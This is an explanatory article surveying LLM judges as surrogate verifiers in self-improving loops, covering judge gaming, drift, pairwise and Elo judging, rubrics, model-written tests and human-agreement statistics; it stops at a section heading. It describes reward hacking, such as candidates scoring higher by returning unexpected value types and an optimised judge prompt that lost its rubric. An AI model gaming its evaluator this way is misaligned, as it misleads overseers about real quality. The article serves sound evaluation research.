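# Using LLM judges as surrogate verifiers: agreement with people, gaming and drift over repeated rounds of selection

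## LLM judges, selection loops and missing answer keys

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades work such as essays, computer programs or answers to questions. It can score an output, choose between two, or simply accept or reject one. Judges cost far less than human readers and work much faster, and developers now use them to improve systems as well as to evaluate finished ones. In a self-improving system, the judge's verdicts determine how the system changes, because the system builds on the outputs, prompts or programs that score well.

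In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture, using its past runs or feedback, to improve its later performance. The feedback can come from the environment, as when a program crashes, or from an evaluator. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that every such loop assumes a reliable metric exists, and that many real applications have none. Developers without such a metric often use an LLM judge as a stopgap.

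The generator is the model, prompt or program being improved (in reinforcement learning, researchers call it the policy). A selection loop produces candidates, scores them, keeps or trains on the best, and repeats. Ground truth is a record of what is correct that does not depend on the judge. A surrogate verifier is a judge, or a set of model-written tests, that stands in for a missing or impractical check of correctness. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) calls a judge reference-free if it receives only the task and the response, and reference-based if it also receives a correct answer to compare with. Most of the judges discussed here are reference-free.

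### One round of a loop

In this invented example, a generator has to work out the final price of an 80-euro coat after a shop cuts the price by 25 per cent and then raises the new price by 25 per cent. The correct answer is 75 euros, since 80 falls to 60 and a quarter of 60 is 15. The generator writes four candidates, and a reference-free judge scores each from 0 to 9.

| Candidate | Content | Correct? | Judge's score |
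|---|---|---|---|
| A | A lucid paragraph explaining that equal percentages cancel; answer 80 | No | 9 |
| B | Neat numbered steps with a slip in the last one; answer 76 | No | 6 |
| C | "60, then 15 more so 75 i think" | Yes | 5 |
| D | Breaks off before reaching an answer | No | 2 |

The loop keeps the top two and asks the generator for four new candidates modelled on them. The new candidates therefore have A's cancelling argument and B's numbered layout, but nothing from C. Suppose they score 9, 9, 8 and 8. The average proxy score (the score that the loop optimises) has risen from 5.5 to 8.5 while the number of correct answers has fallen from one to zero, so anyone who watches only the proxy score would think the round went well.

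The judge in the example consistently errs towards fluent prose, so each round repeats the mistake and builds on it. A judge that scored at random would do less damage over time, because it would sometimes keep C. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes the underlying problem as a judge that scores plausibility instead of correctness. Judge gaming, a form of reward hacking, occurs when selection raises the judge's score without raising the quality that the score is supposed to measure. The term does not imply an intent to deceive, and there is none in the coat example.

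### Four loops, and selection without a loop

The coat round is an example of evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs or texts, has a language model modify the high scorers, and scores the results.

Prompt optimisation searches over instructions without changing the model's weights. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), a judge compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts. An optimiser model then rewrites the losing prompt and returns the new version to the pool.

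Preference training changes the model's weights. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write four answers to each prompt and score them itself from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one. On the coat problem, this procedure would pair A with D, and the correct answer would not be used in training.

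Reinforcement learning uses every candidate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator samples eight answers per prompt, the judge scores each from 0 to 9, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. In the coat example, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so A receives +1.4 and C, the correct answer, receives −0.2. Training would therefore make the correct answer slightly less likely.

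Best-of-N samples N candidates and returns the one the judge scores highest, without training the generator. It would return A, but the error would affect only that output, whereas DPO and GRPO would train it into the weights that produce every later output.

### Why FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed a computed score

The best-known evolutionary loops did not use a language model as the judge. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built for problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. The user supplies a function called "evaluate", which scores candidates. A language model writes candidate programs, and the system runs them, discards those that exceed their limits or return invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores. It then shows the model two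 stored programs, usually high-scoring ones, and asks for a better one.

One problem FunSearch worked on was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three values along each axis, such that no three points lie on a line. Finding a large set is hard, but a computer can easily check whether a proposed set obeys the rule and then score it by counting its points. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but in only four of 140 runs.

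Those odds largely explain the need for a computed score. The results took on the order of a million samples, far too many for people to read, from a model that is prone to plausible falsehoods. The system also puts high scorers, including any false ones, into later prompts as examples to improve on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wanted a graded score that would separate slightly better programs from slightly worse ones. They left theorem proving out of scope in 2023 because they saw no clear way to give partial marks for a proof.

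AlphaEvolve, the successor, can rewrite whole files of code instead of one function, but it still requires a function that maps each solution to one or more numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, say its main limitation is that it handles only problems for which someone can devise an automated evaluator. A separate model call may also grade a property that is hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity, and the system can add that grade to the other scores or discard programs that fail. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimised for evaluation by a language model. Google Cloud's current user guide, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, tells users to compute the score deterministically and not to offload the calculation to an LLM.

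A score that code can compute may still be the wrong one to optimise. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever objective the evaluation code measures. The system cannot edit that code, yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports candidates that raised their score by returning an unexpected type of value. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric, the list of criteria the judge was to apply, with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in 3 out of 5 everywhere. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the prompt that had lost its rubric.

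Still, much of what people want from language models has no "evaluate" function, even an imperfect one. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran evolution with an LLM judge as the only fitness score. They describe the ambition as a move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities". A user can say that a chart should be readable or that an application should meet a client's requirements without being able to program the test. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) gives a more modest motive, noting that companies that classify text with language models need a reasonably good prompt to begin deployment, before they have many human labels.

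### What "no ground truth" can mean

In that last case, unlike the chart, each text in the company's files may well have a right label, but nobody has paid for it yet. The phrase "no ground truth" covers both cases and a third between them, and "correct" does not mean the same thing in all three.

When an answer exists but is hidden or hard to obtain, an output is correct if it matches the facts, regardless of what the judge or any reader thinks. This is true of the coat problem and of Zhou's main experiments, which used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. Zhou kept those answers from the judge and used them as a hidden anchor, a set of items with known answers that serves only to audit the loop. Zhou could then count exactly how often the judge was wrong.

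In other tasks, code can check only part of the answer. In Wahi's contract-compliance tasks, each record holds a human reviewer's decision on whether a clause breaks a policy, the words the reviewer flagged, and a written rationale. Code compares the decisions directly and checks that the words shared by the two flagged passages make up at least half of all the distinct words in them. An LLM decides whether the rationales mean the same. A correct decision doesn't show that the reasoning given for it is correct. The overlap test also failed some extractions that a human reader judged correct, because they left out boilerplate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly separates a rubric's verifiable criteria, for which the grading model must extract a specific value, from its fuzzy criteria, for which the model can only assign credit.

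The quality of a short story or a piece of advice may depend entirely on human judgement. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives aesthetics and creativity as examples. There is no separate fact to check, so "correct" can only mean that the relevant people would accept the output or prefer it to another. A developer has to specify which people and what they are to judge. Two careful readers can disagree without either being mistaken. Liu and colleagues used a more capable model as the "gold standard" for open-ended instructions of this sort. This reference judge provides better evidence than the score the loop was optimising, but agreement with it does not establish that people would approve.

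The usual label, "non-verifiable", hides these differences. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to both ethical deliberation and medical reasoning, although a further test or a year's follow-up would settle many medical questions. The distinction matters because much of the clearest evidence on judges comes from tasks with an answer key that the experimenters kept from the judge. That evidence applies fairly directly to tasks whose answers exist but are hard to obtain. It applies to short stories only by analogy, because fluency is part of what readers want from fiction, whereas in arithmetic it is a distraction.

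A set of labels can also come partly from people and partly from a model. For Wahi's code-quality ratings, senior engineers scored 15 directories of code and a model tuned to match them labelled the other 39, so agreement with the 54 labels is mostly agreement with another model.

### Counting a judge's errors

If there is an answer key, a few ratios describe a judge that accepts or rejects answers. Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong, and the judge accepts 36 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones.

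The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 36 of 40, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 24 of 60, or 0.40. The judge's discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.50. A judge with zero discrimination accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The judge accepted 60 of the 100 answers, a pass rate of 60 per cent, but only 40 per cent are correct. This 20-point difference is the judge–truth gap.

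Zhou writes the gap as a formula. With *a* for the share of answers that are correct,

gap = (1 − *a*) × false-positive rate − *a* × (1 − true-positive rate).

The first term measures wrong answers accepted and the second measures right answers rejected, so the gap is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. Because the terms offset each other, a small gap does not prove that a judge is good. A judge that accepted 20 of the 40 right answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones would report the true pass rate of 40 per cent, even though half of the answers it accepted were wrong.

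### Three kinds of drift

Each of these ratios describes one judge on one batch of outputs, against one standard. Many rounds of selection can change any of them, and the earlier validation is then out of date.

The selection loop is meant to change the generator's outputs, so they drift. Suppose that after several rounds 40 answers in 100 are still right, but the 60 wrong ones have become more persuasive and the same judge now accepts 48 of them. The false-positive rate has doubled from 0.40 to 0.80, discrimination has fallen from 0.50 to 0.10, and the pass rate has risen to 84 per cent with no gain in accuracy. Zhou measured a rise of this kind. The original false-positive rate was accurate for the wrong answers the generator wrote at the time, but it no longer writes answers like those.

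The judge can drift too. A provider may replace the underlying model, and in the design of Yuan and colleagues the same model generates and judges the answers, so every round of training changes both. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained a model to judge as well as to answer, and tracked how often its judgments agreed with human rankings. On one measure, agreement was 57.7 per cent in the first iteration, 66.6 in the second, then 63.4 and 63.0. Scores from different rounds of such a loop are not on a common scale. Freezing the judge avoids this, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a stagnant judge as a cause of reward hacking, since the generator keeps improving while the judge does not.

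Finally, people change their minds about what they want. For example, reviewers might accept or reject 100 summaries, and a judge might give the same verdict on 90. After a month of reading summaries, the reviewers decide to reject any that leave out a caveat, and they reverse 15 of their acceptances, all on summaries that the judge had also accepted. Agreement falls to 75 per cent, though neither the summaries nor the judge has changed. Running the judge again on the old summaries would not reveal the problem, because its verdicts would still match 90 of the old labels, so the developers would have to ask the reviewers to judge the summaries again.

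## Choosing what the judge decides

A developer can ask an LLM judge for a number, a preference between two candidates, a checklist of criteria met, or a set of tests to run. The training method limits the choice, since GRPO needs a score for every answer while DPO and best-of-N can work from preferences alone. Within those limits, the form of the verdict affects how much compute judging takes and which mistakes carry over to the next round.

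### Absolute scores

The judge in the coat example gave absolute scores, the simplest form of judgment. Scoring N candidates takes N calls. The developer can add new candidates without rejudging the old ones, and can set a minimum score.

When a judge scores each candidate without seeing the others, the weak point is the scale, because the judge has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. If it gives most competent answers an 8, selection among them is close to random. Some developers have the judge work out its own answer before scoring, which at least gives it something to compare with.

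It is easy to check whether a judge gives the same score twice. Zhao and colleagues had their judge score the same charts repeatedly at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between charts rather than noise between repeats. It was 0.895 for a single score and 0.988 for the average of ten. Scores for poor charts varied more than scores for good ones. These are good figures, but they measure only consistency, which the judge in the coat example would also show if it gave A a 9 every time.

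### Comparing two candidates

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two candidates and names the better one, so it needs no scoring scale. However, the verdict is only relative, so if both candidates are wrong, a wrong answer still wins. Comparing every pair also takes much more compute as the number of candidates grows, since four candidates make 6 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Judges can also favour a candidate for its position in the prompt, so a careful developer runs each pair in both orders.

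Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, used comparisons in loops that edit one candidate at a time, where comparisons take the least computation. They modified three existing systems. GEPA evolves prompts by having a language model reflect on a prompt's performance and rewrite it, while ADRS and ShinkaEvolve evolve programs. Each system normally accepts an edited version (the child) only if it earns a higher task reward than its parent. The researchers replaced this test with a pairwise validator, a frozen language model that reads the outputs of parent and child on three training examples and picks the better output for each. The child enters the pool if it wins at least two of the three.

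In the variant called Adaptive Focus, the validator also receives one of three instructions. Under the narrowest, it judges which final answer is better. Under the next, it also looks for a clear chain of reasoning, and under the broadest it weighs correctness alongside completeness, clarity and formatting. Every ten iterations, another model call reviews recent decisions and picks the instruction for the next ten. Runs tended to drift towards the broadest instruction, which is slightly worrying because on the coat problem it would give A credit for its prose. Adaptive Focus still uses 12 to 30 labelled validation examples per task to choose which accepted prompt to edit next.

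Liu, Wang and colleagues tested prompt evolution with five model configurations on four tasks: answering multi-step questions, checking claims, following instructions and removing personal information. Adaptive Focus matched or beat GEPA with its full reward in 17 of the 20 combinations. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy on instruction following rose from 75.6 to 87.2 per cent. The worst result was a fall from 79.2 to 66.0 on removing personal information, with Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. The researchers' headline claim is that validators match or beat the baseline in all 20 combinations, but they counted the best of six variants for each combination, chosen after seeing the test scores. The test sets have only 30 or 50 items, so a single item can change a score by two or three points.

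The word "reward-free" may be misleading for another reason. In the appendix, the validator runs after GEPA's own check that the child improved on the training examples, and a child goes forward only if it passes both. If the experiments ran that way, the task reward still screened candidates and the validator was a second filter.

The experiments on programs also included a version with absolute scoring, in which the same validator scored each program alone. Comparison gave a better final result than absolute scoring in eight of ten settings, tied in one and lost narrowly in one. In ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing task, where a higher score is better, absolute scoring ended at 1.12, comparison at 1.88 and the full task reward at 1.79. The absolute scores were also used to choose which programs to edit next, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the scoring method. Comparison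 without any reward beat the full reward in only four of the ten settings. The most successful variant used the system's full evaluator to choose parents and added comparison. Comparison therefore looks better than absolute scoring here, but a computed score is still useful where one exists.

### Tournaments and Elo ratings

A loop with a large pool needs a ranking, and Elo ratings, which come from chess, can build one from a sample of the possible pairs. Before each match, the two ratings give a candidate's expected score:

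expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

After the match, the candidate's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score). The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* limits how much a rating can change in one match. With *K* = 32, a candidate rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.36 against one rated 1700. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and its opponent loses the same number. If it loses, its rating drops by about 12.

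Soft Elo, the other main variant from Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses such ratings to choose parents and drops the validation rewards during evolution. Each child starts at 1600 and plays its parent and three random members of the pool, on three examples each. The loop then picks the next parent at random, favouring high ratings. "Soft" refers to a confidence weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies *K*. This weight is the average probability that the generator assigned to the tokens of its own previous response, so it measures the generator's confidence in its wording, not the validator's confidence in the verdict.

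Soft Elo matched or beat the full-reward baseline in 13 of the 20 combinations. It needed about 2.4 times as many model calls as the baseline, while Adaptive Focus needed 1.7 times as many. On multi-step questions with Qwen3-8B, Soft Elo scored 59.3 per cent and the baseline scored 77.0, and three runs with different random seeds gave 57.6, 68.4 and 61.2. The final step also used labels, because the reported prompt was the one with the best validation score.

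*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger tournament, run within Google's multi-agent system for proposing scientific hypotheses. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 write hypotheses for a research goal, review them with the help of web searches, and enter them at a rating of 1200. A ranking agent compares weaker hypotheses in a single step and stronger ones through a simulated debate between scientists. Another agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. These have to win their own matches and never replace the originals, which protects a good idea from a bad revision. In 2,000 test matches with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a simple comparison prompt favoured the hypothesis presented second, and the debate prompt almost removed this position bias.

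Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses earned higher ratings than earlier ones. But the ratings come from the system's own judge. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are not based on independent ground truth, so they compared them with outside evidence.

The strongest check used GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions whose answer key played no part in the ratings. Higher-rated answers were correct more often on average, and the top-rated answer was correct on 78.4 per cent of the questions. This is evidence that the ratings track correctness, at least where a settled answer exists and the model may partly know it. The evidence that refining the top-rated answers improves correctness is weaker. On 134 questions, accuracy was 70.9 per cent for the best original answer and 75.4 per cent for the best refined one, but the 95 per cent confidence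 interval for the gain ran from −2 to 11 points.

Experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 open research goals without knowing which system had written each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best. This shows a slight preference at most, since the ranks 1 to 4 average 2.5. Four LLM judges also ranked Co-Scientist first across 15 goals, but two of them were Gemini models, as is Co-Scientist's own judge.

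The laboratory results are more impressive. Oncologists picked five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. This suggests that the system and the oncologists together chose well, but testing the ratings would also require trying drugs that the tournament ranked low, and the paper reports no such comparison.

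### Rubrics

A rubric breaks one large question into several small ones. The judge marks each criterion as met (*v* = 1) or unmet (*v* = 0), each criterion has a weight *w*, and the score is the weighted share that the candidate meets:

score = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ).

Here is a possible rubric for the coat problem, applied to the three candidates that reached an answer.

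| Criterion | Weight | A (answer 80) | B (answer 76) | C (answer 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the rise from the reduced price | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the price after the cut | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains its reasoning clearly | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States one final price | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted score** | **10** | **0.3** | **1.0** | **0.8** |

C's score is (5 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. The rubric corrects the original judge's worst mistake, which was to put A first. The weights help, because with equal weights A would score 0.5 and C 0.75. But B gets full marks despite its slip because the rubric has no criterion for correct arithmetic, and gaps like this leave room for judge gaming.

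Zhao and colleagues' system, MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), writes the rubric automatically. A decomposer agent turns the user's request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. A creator agent then writes four candidate solutions. The system runs them, discards any that fail to produce an output, and passes the rest to a judge agent, which marks each requirement as met or unmet and comments on what is missing. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets, with all requirements weighted equally. The best candidate survives unchanged, and the creator uses the judge's comments to revise the top two into new candidates. The experiments ran three rounds, with GPT-4.1-nano as the creator and the stronger GPT-4o as the judge.

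One of the main benefits of a rubric is that the comments list unmet requirements, so the creator can see what to fix. When Zhao and colleagues gave the creator only the numerical score, without the comments, the result on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.9 to 54.3 out of 100.

MADE's results look strong on all four benchmarks, but what they mean depends on who graded the final outputs.

| Benchmark | Task | Comparison | MADE | Final grader |
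|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI | Building AI software | 39.9% of requirements met | 61.9% | Not named |
| InfoBench, hard set | Instructions with many constraints | 72% perfect passes | 95% | Not named |
| BigGen | Reasoning, planning and other abilities | 4.28 out of 5 | 4.90 | Judge agent |
| MatPlotBench | Drawing charts | 46.2 out of 100 | 59.9 | Judge agent, using a reference chart |

On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the judge agent both guided selection and gave the final grade, so gaming of the judge could account for part of the rise. The MatPlotBench figure is somewhat more informative because the final grade measured similarity to a reference chart. For DevAI and InfoBench, the paper reports percentages without saying who or what decided whether an output met a requirement. Those gains may be real, but a reader can't treat them as independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues also did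 not compare the judge's marks with people's. The experiments therefore show that a loop can raise an LLM's rubric score within three rounds, but not how much of the rise a human user would notice.

The DevAI comparison also overstates the loop's gains. The 39.9 per cent is the score of GPT-Pilot, a separate coding agent. MADE's own first generation met 48.5 per cent of the requirements before any evolution, so the three rounds added 13.4 points rather than 22. Over the same rounds, the share of tasks that MADE solved completely fell from 3.64 to 1.82 per cent, which is consistent with a drop from two tasks to one out of 55. A difference of one task is too small to support a conclusion, but meeting more requirements on average doesn't necessarily mean completing more tasks.

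### Tests written by a second model

If the output is a program or a data file, a second model can write tests for it and a computer can run them. Confident prose doesn't affect a test's result, the result is usually the same each time, and a developer can read the test's code. But a test covers only what its author thought to check, and tests are of little use for judging a short story.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, used such tests to evolve skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent reads before it attempts a task. They worked with 85 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that comes with its own tests for each task. The loop runs as follows:

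1. A generator writes a skill and uses it to carry out the task.
2. A surrogate verifier, which is a separate session of the same model, receives the task instruction, the input files and the generator's outputs. It does not receive the generator's reasoning, the skill or the benchmark's hidden tests. From this it writes tests of its own.
3. If any test fails, the verifier writes a diagnosis and the generator revises the skill.
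4. If every test passes, the system reruns the skill in a clean environment and applies the hidden tests. The generator learns only whether it passed.
5. A full pass ends the search. After a failure, the verifier writes harder tests, so that the metric changes along with the skill.

This loop uses some ground truth. It can check skills against the hidden tests up to five times per task, and if no skill passes them all, it keeps the one with the best score on them. Agents using the evolved skills passed 71.1 per cent of the tasks, against 53.5 per cent with human-written skills and 30.6 per cent with none, but these results come from the same hidden tests that helped to select the evolved skills.

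The paper's averages give a rough estimate of how the surrogate tests would do alone. The loop ran the hidden tests only after a skill had passed every surrogate test, which happened 2.4 times per task, or about 204 times in all. The search ends when a skill passes all the hidden tests, and ten of the 85 tasks never reached that point, so at most 75 of those runs were full passes. More than 60 per cent of the skills that passed the surrogate tests therefore failed the hidden ones. Some may have failed only because the rerun went differently, but a loop without the hidden tests would have accepted them all.

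One task was to find the orbital period of a planet to five decimal places. The verifier worked out its own estimate and accepted anything within 1 per cent of it, so the skill passed all 15 surrogate tests but failed one of the four hidden tests. Later the verifier made its tests stricter and rejected a period of 3.24156 days because its own estimate was 3.24158, even though the rejected answer was more accurate. The verifier has no answer key, so it can't tell whether the generator's answer or its own estimate is wrong.

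Zhang, Fan and colleagues also ran the loop without the surrogate verifier, so the generator received only the pass or fail result from the hidden evaluation. The pass rate fell from 71.1 to 41.1 per cent, slightly below the 42.4 per cent that an agent achieved by reading the background documents without evolving any skill. Each ablation was a single run, but the large drop suggests that a generator can learn almost nothing useful from a bare "fail". The experiment removed the tests, the diagnoses and up to 15 extra revisions together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

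*Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes reSolve, a system that uses a verifier to rank candidate skills. reSolve writes four skills for a task and gives each to a fresh agent in a clean environment. The verifier, which cannot see the hidden tests or reference answers, inspects each skill and the resulting files, then writes new tests for that candidate. If no candidate fully passes the hidden grader, reSolve keeps the two that pass the highest share of the verifier's tests, writes two revisions of each, and repeats the step once more if necessary. Because every candidate faces different tests, their scores are not strictly comparable, and Liu, Ren and colleagues treat them only as a rough guide for ranking.

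When the ablation removed the surrogate score from the choice of which skills to keep, the average reward across 86 SkillsBench tasks fell from 74.9 to 66.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the change: −14.3 to −4.5 points). Taken at face value, this result means that ranking skills by the surrogate score helps, though less than the whole verifier did in CoEvoSkills.

The 74.9 per cent counts the better result on each task, whether it came from the evolved skill or the human-written one. The evolved skills alone fully passed 169 of 258 trials, compared with 148 for the human-written skills and 188 for the better of the two. The ablations may not have been scored this way. A version with a simpler search scored 59.4 per cent, which would be impossible if it had also counted the better of the two, because the human-written skills alone scored 60.1 per cent. If the version without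 surrogate ranking was also scored without that rule, part of the 8.9-point difference comes from the rule and not from the verifier.

Neither paper reports a run in which the surrogate tests guided the search without a hidden grader, even though a developer with no answer key would have to work that way.

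## Measuring agreement with people before the loop starts

A developer with no answer key can still check whether people would accept the outputs the judge accepts. The best time to check is before the first round, when the judge's mistakes have not yet shaped the generator.

### Building the comparison

The developer first draws a random sample of outputs from the generator that the loop will start with. The sample needs plenty of bad outputs because they are used to estimate the false-positive rate, the most important number for a selection loop. If 80 of 100 sampled answers are good, only 20 remain for that estimate.

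Several people then label every item, using the same instructions as the judge and without seeing its verdicts or one another's. A trial run helps, because instructions that seemed clear to their author often turn out to be vague. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, wrote criteria for judging how chatbots reply to people with psychosis. They tried the criteria on three practice cases and refined the definitions that raters disagreed on. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ran a pilot of 350 tasks and required 80 per cent accuracy before the real labelling began.

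The judge's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with one another. If two careful readers agree on 75 per cent of items, a judge that agrees with each of them on 74 per cent does about as well as a third reader would. On a task where people agree 95 per cent of the time, 74 per cent agreement would be poor.

Small samples give only rough estimates of agreement. An observed agreement of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way with 100 items, and about 20 points with 15.

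### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it makes raters look more reliable than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two people label the same 100 summaries and each accepts 80 at random, they will agree on 68 on average.

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
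|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 accepts** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Rater 1 rejects** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 summaries, or 80 per cent. But two people who each accepted 80 per cent at random, without reading anything, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *P*ₒ for the observed agreement and *P*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

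kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The table shows why 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.375 here. Rater 2 accepts half of the 20 summaries that rater 1 rejects. A judge that accepted every summary would also agree with each rater 80 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and a loop could not use it to select anything.

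The gap also appears in real data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the judge and experts agreed on 80 per cent of items, but kappa was 0.59 because one rating category dominated.

Kappa tends to fall as one verdict becomes more common, even if the raters are just as careful, so kappas from different tasks are hard to compare. On a five-point scale, unweighted kappa treats 4 versus 5 as just as large a disagreement as 1 versus 5, although weighted versions fix this. Kappa also doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. A judge that wrongly accepts ten outputs can have the same kappa as one that wrongly rejects ten, but only the first puts bad outputs into the next round. Reporting the true-positive and false-positive rates alongside kappa, with the human labels treated as correct, helps show this difference.

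### Correlation

If the judge gives scores, a developer can check whether it puts outputs in the same order as people. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation based on every pair of outputs. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rho is another rank correlation, while Pearson's *r* measures how closely the judge's scores and people's scores follow a straight line.

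Correlation doesn't show whether a judge is harsh or lenient. This doesn't matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but it does in a loop that keeps anything above a fixed score. A judge that scored every essay two points below the teacher would correlate perfectly with the teacher but never give the same mark, and such a loop would throw out good essays. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

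A correlation over the whole sample can also hide poor agreement about the best outputs. A judge might separate terrible essays from competent ones but order the ten best at random, and those ten are the ones a loop keeps. Recomputing the correlation among the high scorers would reveal this, if the sample is large enough.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics comes with a threshold for deciding whether to use the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

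1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the LLM's label matches them.
2. Compute the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. Run a significance test of whether the LLM's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
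4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the LLM succeeds, and 0.5 or more is a pass.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the LLM does at least as well as one annotator on 85, and the annotator does at least as well as the LLM on 90. With an allowance of ε = 0.1, the LLM's 0.85 is above the required 0.80, but the difference is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.16). With ε = 0.2, the requirement falls to 0.70 and the LLM passes (*p* ≈ 0.002). The same figures can therefore qualify a judge to replace an expert, for whom the larger allowance is used, but not a crowd worker.

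Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. A model could pass one part of a task and struggle with another. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The same annotators have to label the whole sample, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the LLM's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. The LLM passes if the test rules out, at the 5 per cent level, an increase in disagreement of more than a tenth.

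Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt. The figure rises to 95 using each judge's best prompt for each dataset, but this is generous because nobody would know the best prompt in advance. Results varied greatly by task, with every judge passing on a set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a set about loneliness, even though people agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness set (alpha of 0.90). About 100 items were often enough to show that a judge passes.

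Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2. The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, and in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Human agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. Such low agreement is a problem for anyone who wants a loop to optimise what people prefer.

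### Evidence from medicine, law and question answering

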